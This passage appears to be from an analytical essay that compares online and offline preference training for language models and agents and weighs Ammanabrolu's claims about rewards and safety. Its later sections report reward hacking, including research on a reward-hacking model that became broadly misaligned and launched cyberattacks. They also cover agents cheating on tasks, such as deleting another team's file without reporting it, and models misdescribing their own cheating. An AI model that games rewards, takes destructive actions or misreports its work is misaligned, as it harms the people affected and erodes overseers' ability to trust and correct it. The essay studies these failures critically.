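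| Training | Steps between updates | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions. Here, a version of GPT-4 judges the responses, and the scores are corrected for length.

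Fresh data made a clear difference on both tests. The choice of loss made almost no difference on mathematics, where all the online and semi-online results were within two points of one another. Online DPO beat GRPO by eight points on AlpacaEval. On ArenaHard, another test of instruction following, GRPO won by 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o as judge. Ammanabrolu's criticism therefore applies to DPO on fixed data, and a developer can address it by using fresh data while keeping DPO's loss.

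The semi-online results also weaken the case for learning in "realtime". On mathematics, replies from a model up to 100 steps out of date worked as well as fresh ones. Lanchantin and colleagues found a 100-step interval too unstable for instruction following, so they used 5 or 10 steps. Even their offline DPO used replies that the starting model had written before training. The training was therefore personalized at first, but it kept correcting the starting model's mistakes after the model had changed.

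These experiments used one model and tasks with a single reply, and the reward model for instruction following favoured long answers. The size of the advantage varies. Lambert, summarising several earlier comparisons, puts DPO only "a hair behind" RL and considers the starting model and the data far more important than the algorithm. In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), GRPO and an offline, group-based form of DPO started from the same SFT model and scored 47.4 and 47.3 on the final ranking of games when trained with a single reward for search quality. When the reward combined several goals, GRPO became unstable.

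### Why fresh data help

It isn't obvious that fresh data should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the reward model in RLHF learns from the same human comparisons that DPO uses. Its scores for new replies contain no new human judgements, and processing the existing information can lose some of it but can't add any. They prove that online and offline training have the same best policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

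They also doubt the usual argument about learning from one's own mistakes. That argument concerns a learner that makes a mistake and has to recover, whereas a language model normally can't take back a token it has written.

And yet online training did better in their own experiments. They trained models to summarise posts, using DPO's loss and the same settings throughout so that only the data differed. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. With GPT-4o as judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training. Nearly tripling the number of examples for online training barely helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more data.

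Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. On this account, a network can learn a fairly simple standard of judgement from a limited number of comparisons, and RL can search for a policy that meets it. Offline DPO has to use the same comparisons to learn the harder skill of writing summaries directly. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy.

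If they are right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When they tested this with summaries of only two words, online training added about one point at most. They then scored summaries by their overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging by that standard requires the human's text, which a model could then reproduce. Online training gave no improvement in that test.

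Ammanabrolu seems to be right that online training helps, at least for summaries, but "personalized learning" may not be the reason. His explanation is more plausible for agents, which can learn to recover from mistakes such as walking into the wrong room. When a game or a software test supplies the reward, each new attempt produces information that wasn't in any earlier dataset, so the main reason to expect fresh data to be useless doesn't apply. Swamy and colleagues also predict a larger gap between online and offline training on agentic tasks that need long-range planning.

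### Agents that take many steps

Ammanabrolu's recent work shows that online RL can greatly improve small agents. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TextWorld, which generates small text adventures. PPO raised its success rate from 17% to 88% in games with two rooms and three objects, and from 3% to 51% in games with eight rooms and twelve objects. On real programming tasks, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 4% to 22%. They found that a few demonstrations speed up RL, and that a mixture of SFT and RL gives the best results under a fixed budget. But all the RL algorithms they compared were online, so the experiments don't show how well training on fixed preference data would have worked.

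Online RL is slow and expensive for agents, because each attempt may involve many steps and paid services. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, spent about $350 on web searches for 50 training steps of GRPO, and each training step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent offline, with SFT and then DPO on 21,000 pairs of its own attempts. It scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, compared with 25.5 for a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with online RL.

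That comparison overstates the strength of offline training. WebExplorer, an RL-trained agent of the same size as OffSeeker, scored 31.8, and the two agents won three benchmarks each. Most of OffSeeker's score also came from imitation, since it had already reached 24.2 before DPO. The benefit of RL varied widely among the other agents whose results Zhou and colleagues collected. RL raised one 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 28.3 after SFT to 44.1, while a 9-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1. These systems differ in their data and tools as well as their training, so their scores can't settle whether online RL works better than offline training.

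Chen and Yuille (2026) made a closer comparison in *Agentic-DPO*. Their method starts with records of an expert completing tasks. At each step, the current model proposes four actions, and the method discards any that match the expert's. It then selects the remaining action to which the model assigns the highest probability and uses DPO's loss to train the model to prefer the expert's action over that one. The model never carries out the actions it proposes, so training doesn't require running the environment. After a while, the updated model proposes new actions and the process repeats.

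On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 21.7% of tasks after SFT, 40.0% after GRPO and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. The difference between GRPO and Agentic-DPO is well within the margin of error, but a GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, while an Agentic-DPO step took only 1.6 times as long. A form of DPO that compared whole attempts averaged 20.9%, and its results varied wildly, so performance depends heavily on which actions the pairs compare.

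Agentic-DPO is personalized learning in almost exactly Ammanabrolu's sense, since it finds the model's likely mistakes and corrects them, but it does this without online RL. The mistakes may not need to come from a very recent version of the model. On a separate test of tool use, Chen and Yuille found that the 9-billion-parameter model did about as well after one round of proposed actions as after several, though a 2-billion-parameter model benefited from more rounds.

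The method needs an expert, and it treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, even if it would have worked. It also trains the model only in situations the expert reached, so an agent that makes a mistake may end up in a situation for which the data contains no correct action. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that online interaction may still be better for tasks that require exploration far beyond the expert's data. Ammanabrolu's laundry example is such a task, because nobody knows the best method in advance.

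## Rewards, human values and safety

An agent that explores beyond an expert's data needs a reward that is higher for its good attempts than for its bad ones. Ammanabrolu's case therefore depends on rewards representing what people want well enough to align an agent, and his own lectures contain several good reasons to doubt that they can.

### Reward hacking and the "partial" fix

Ammanabrolu lists reward hacking as "Problem 0" and illustrates it with a film review. If the reward is a positive-sentiment score, the policy could score very well by writing "Amaze brilliant great yay 10/10 -IGN", which is neither natural nor useful as a review.

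He calls the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model "The (Partial) Fix". The slides don't explain why it is only partial, but the formula for the best policy suggests that a reward can still outweigh the penalty. Suppose the starting model is a million times less likely to write the string of superlatives than the natural review, and the string's reward is higher by 1. The best policy then writes the string about once for every 45 natural reviews if the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, but about 485 times for every natural review if β is 0.05.

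A fluent reward hack is harder to stop. The starting model might be only ten times less likely to write a gushing paragraph that could be about any film than to write the good review. If the gushing paragraph also earns a reward higher by 1, then even with β = 0.1 the best policy writes it about 2,200 times as often as the good review. The penalty measures how unusual a text is, regardless of its quality, so a larger β would suppress the gushing paragraph but also hold back real improvements.

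### What pairwise preferences leave out

A reward model trained on people's comparisons of replies should be harder to fool than a sentiment score. Ammanabrolu has several doubts about comparisons, but he sees their appeal, since people can't always say why they like something and a second reply gives them a reference point.

Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce that pattern. If 70% of people choose the first reply in each of those pairs, the Bradley–Terry model fits best by giving all three replies the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair. A group's preferences can be circular even if each person's are consistent, as when three people rank the replies ABC, BCA and CAB and each pair is decided by majority vote. Ammanabrolu similarly complains that human preferences are "long-tailed" and that averaging them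 into one reward model is "not ideal".

Comparisons also don't record people's reasons, so when a policy starts hacking the reward, its developers can't easily find out what the reward model is wrongly rewarding. People often like only part of an answer, which a single choice between two answers can't record. In Ammanabrolu's example, one reply opens with a sentence that is factual but uninformative, and the other with one that is informative but unverifiable.

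### Two remedies from 2023 and 2024

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues, including Ammanabrolu, asked annotators to mark the errors in answers to factual questions. They trained one reward model to find irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in each part of a sentence, another to find false or unverifiable claims in each sentence, and a third to judge whether the whole answer was complete. During PPO, they applied each score at the end of the segment being judged, so a false second sentence lowered the reward at the end of that sentence.

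They first tested the timing of rewards by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text. The same toxicity detector scored either the finished text or each sentence as it appeared. The worst score among four samples averaged 0.192 before this training, 0.130 after training with a single reward, and 0.081 after training with a reward per sentence. This is good evidence that denser rewards make RL more efficient, but not that the reward was closer to what people want, because the same detector also did the final scoring.

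The question-answering experiment bears more directly on human preferences. A reward model trained on overall preferences predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would get 50%, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its comparisons. The policy trained on fine-grained rewards made fewer errors of each kind than the one trained on overall preferences. Yet when people compared the two policies' whole answers to 200 questions, they preferred the fine-grained policy's answer on 61 (30.5%) and the other's on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be due to chance.

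The three rewards also counterbalanced one another. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 and the policy copied long stretches of its source passages, which earned high scores from the completeness model. When they removed the factuality model, the policy gave short answers containing made-up information. The balance depends on weights that the researchers chose by hand.

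In their study, marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer took 15. That makes a demonstration two and a half times as expensive as feedback, rather than the ten times shown on Ammanabrolu's slides.

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), again including Ammanabrolu, addressed the hidden reasons behind a reward model's scores. Their model, CLoud, first writes a critique of a reply, then bases its score on the prompt, the reply and the critique, whereas ordinary reward models score the reply in a single pass. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies, CLoud beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. When each model chose the best of 16 replies, the win rate of CLoud's choices was 1.84 points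 higher at the smaller size and 0.89 points higher at the larger.

CLoud worked best when it learned to score from its own critiques. Training it on a stronger model's critiques instead cut those win rates by 3.31 and 1.56 points, which fits Ammanabrolu's view that models should learn from their own outputs. But the experiment used no human feedback. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the original critiques, chose the preferred replies and judged the best-of-16 comparison. Ankner and colleagues say human critiques would have been ideal.

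Reward models that write critiques have since become their own research field. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes models that score one reply or compare several, explain the verdict and suggest improvements. One of them, DeepSeek-GRM, also writes the principles behind its scores. *EnGRICH* (2026) returns to human critiques, which CLoud lacked, and checks whether a model's critique makes the same points. A reward model that picks the right reply for the wrong reasons would therefore score badly. If people raised four points and the model made six claims, three of which match, its score is 2 × 3 / (6 + 4), or 0.6.

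Verifiable rewards avoid human judgement. Ammanabrolu defines them as having "~0 error" for the actual task, but he is wry about them in his safety lecture. On a slide about how to "side step" hard problems, he recommends maths, code and games and adds, "Humans are messy, ignore them".

### GALAD and social norms

In the abstracts of his talks, Ammanabrolu ties alignment to human feedback but doesn't say that acting in an environment gives an agent better values. That claim is partly an inference from his work on text games. PEARLS Lab lists its project on social values under human preference alignment, next to RLHF, and its project on text games under a different heading.

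Ammanabrolu argues that whether an action is harmful depends on the situation. Taking a lantern is harmless in your own home, for example, but is theft in someone else's. Zork rewards the player for breaking into a house and stealing, so an agent that learns only from the score learns to do both.

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an agent called GALAD to play such games with less harm. They started with Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday conduct. Delphi was too slow to run at every move, so they used it to train a model a hundredth of its size that proposes actions. They trained this small model to imitate recorded play in other games, weighting each example by one minus Delphi's probability that the action was bad, so a probability of 90% gave a weight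 of 0.1. An RL agent then chose among the proposed actions, learning only from the game's points.

The researchers tested GALAD on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 games whose code labels actions as good or bad. CMPS, the best earlier agent designed to avoid harm, uses a morality model to steer its choices during RL.

| Agent | Harm score | Game completed (%) | Harm per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
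| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with a penalty for harm in the reward | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD steered by the game's own harm labels | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

The 25% reduction in harmful behaviour reported in the abstract is in harm per point of completion. The harm score itself fell by 15%. GALAD's average completion was 4% higher, in relative terms, than the next best agent's. But every agent completed less than 4% of a game on average, so the agents never reached most of the later moral choices.

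The row with a penalty in the reward matters most for the premise about rewards. Putting the norms into the reward made the agent both more harmful and worse at the games than leaving them in the action proposals. Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising two goals at once. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the penalty came from a smaller model than Delphi. But GALAD was aligned by selective imitation before RL began, which makes it a poor example of alignment by reward. It is a good example of grounding, with values drawn from written judgements and situations drawn from games.

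The norms are also uncertain. Jiminy Cricket's labels ignore what happened earlier in the game. Crowd workers who read the preceding 15 turns agreed with the labels on whether an action was good or bad only 67% of the time. This result supports judging actions in context, but the workers also disagreed with one another, and the researchers acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards Western norms.

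### Ammanabrolu's views on safety

In *Agent Safety, Security, and Society*, a spring 2026 lecture, Ammanabrolu defines an agent as value-aligned if its actions are measurably close to those of a person who holds certain values. This makes alignment testable, but it covers only behaviour, so an agent that behaves well because someone is watching would pass. The definition also gives little guidance for tasks no person could do.

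He then uses three specifications to explain why alignment is hard. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the reward function, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves after optimising that reward. In the film example, these are a convincing positive review, the sentiment score, and "Amaze brilliant great yay". A reward can fail to capture the designer's wishes, and Ammanabrolu adds that those wishes may be bad for other people. He gives the example of companion chatbots optimised for engagement, whose users can't see what the system is rewarded for.

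Another slide reads "Not Safety vs Capability, Safety AND Capability". He argues that nobody will use a safety method that greatly reduces capability, and that nobody is likely to adopt a very risky way of gaining capability. An earlier version of the lecture, *Societal Impacts and Agent Safety*, lacks this slide, but the winter 2026 version has it, so the slogan seems recent. He is less optimistic on an older slide, kept near the end of the spring lecture, where he warns that most safety methods do reduce capability somewhat and that economic incentives usually favour more autonomy. He calls government policy and human design choices "critical to curbing this".

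He also proposes rewarding systems that seek human oversight and discouraging fully autonomous ones. Agents would then learn deference as part of RL training. Like any reward, this one could be hacked, for instance by an agent that asks permission for trivial steps but not for dangerous ones.

His February 2026 lecture on RL has a very different tone. To the suggestion that RLHF is only for "AI Safety", he answers "No <3". He says RLHF also improves reasoning and calibrates confidence, and is "not the lobotomy algorithm". He writes that "AI Safety" is "mostly just legal coverage" and that users should define safety when they use the model, especially in businesses.

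A change of mind probably doesn't explain the slide, because the winter version of his safety lecture, from the same course and term, already contains the views on safety described above. The scare quotes may indicate that "AI Safety" there means the refusals companies train into chatbots to protect themselves. A bank and a hospital might well want different refusals. If so, he can dismiss such refusals and still worry about agents that deceive their overseers.

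This leaves part of the conflict unresolved. In his safety lecture, he defines safety broadly, from blocking malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs to preventing human extinction, and warns about "bad actors". Bad actors are also users, so if users define safety, someone else still has to set limits for those who want to do harm. That is presumably the role of the government policy. He doesn't say where the users' authority should end.

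### Does harmlessness cost helpfulness?

On the same slide, Ammanabrolu claims that "harmlessness" training "directly reduces" helpfulness and calls achieving both a very difficult optimisation problem. GALAD is evidence against the unqualified claim, since it caused less harm and performed slightly better at the games.

OpenAI has since run a larger test. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced training on when to refuse with training on what a safe answer contains. In the RL stage, one model scores a reply's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product. A detailed answer that enables serious harm therefore gets zero however helpful it is, whereas in a weighted sum like that of Wu and colleagues, enough helpfulness could make up for a complete lack of safety. A bare refusal is safe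 but gets little reward, and one with an explanation and alternatives gets more.

One experiment compared a refusal-trained model with a new model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automatic graders rated the two equally safe but scored the new model about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activities, though its failures were probably less severe.

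This is strong evidence that the refusal-trained model was giving up helpfulness unnecessarily. It doesn't show that a model can become harmless without losing any helpfulness, because the results don't include a model without safety training. The grading also counts safety advice and alternatives as help, though someone who wanted the forbidden details may disagree. Yuan and colleagues say that putting too much emphasis on harmlessness makes models refuse too much. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

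Ammanabrolu could fairly reply that a carefully designed reward was what the difficult problem needed. That reply fits "Safety AND Capability" much better than it fits "directly reduces".

### Does RL align agents?

The more serious challenge is that RL can make a model worse in ways nobody rewarded. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to hack rewards in the company's real coding environments also became misaligned more broadly. Qi, Wright and colleagues followed this up in August 2026 with a reward-hacking model called Hacker-Opus, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. The model they started from never launched unauthorised cyberattacks, and they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind real cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic admits in its assessment of those incidents that its pre-release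 checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned some hacks through RL and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour otherwise barely changed. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also trained their model on synthetic documents, so what a model learns before RL may matter a good deal.

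Cheating is common. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

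Ammanabrolu wants safety methods that can oversee around 100 million requests. If one in a hundred of those requests gave an agent a similar chance to cheat, even the lowest rate of cheating, 0.8%, would produce 8,000 cases.

Ammanabrolu could reply that the reward caused these failures, not RL. His three specifications describe this kind of failure, and Anthropic's response, which includes fixing or removing environments that encourage misbehaviour, fits the same diagnosis. But if every failure is blamed on the reward, the premise is true almost by definition. The practical question is whether developers can write good enough rewards for long and complicated tasks. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to get harder to remove as models get smarter.

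He could also point to the spread in Gray Swan's results, since a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra evidently needn't cheat often. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, but according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, it concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. Neither set of tests shows whether better rewards made the difference. Developers also use supervised training and filtered data, and GALAD's results suggest that these can do more than a penalty in the reward. Accepting this means giving up the idea that rewards are enough on their own, but Ammanabrolu can do so easily, because his list of "levers" for safety includes a model's prior training and its environments as well as its rewards.

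His proposal to reward agents for seeking oversight is the most direct answer to cheating, but it depends on agents recognising when to ask. Britain's AISI found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent that believes a shortcut is permitted would have no reason to ask about it.
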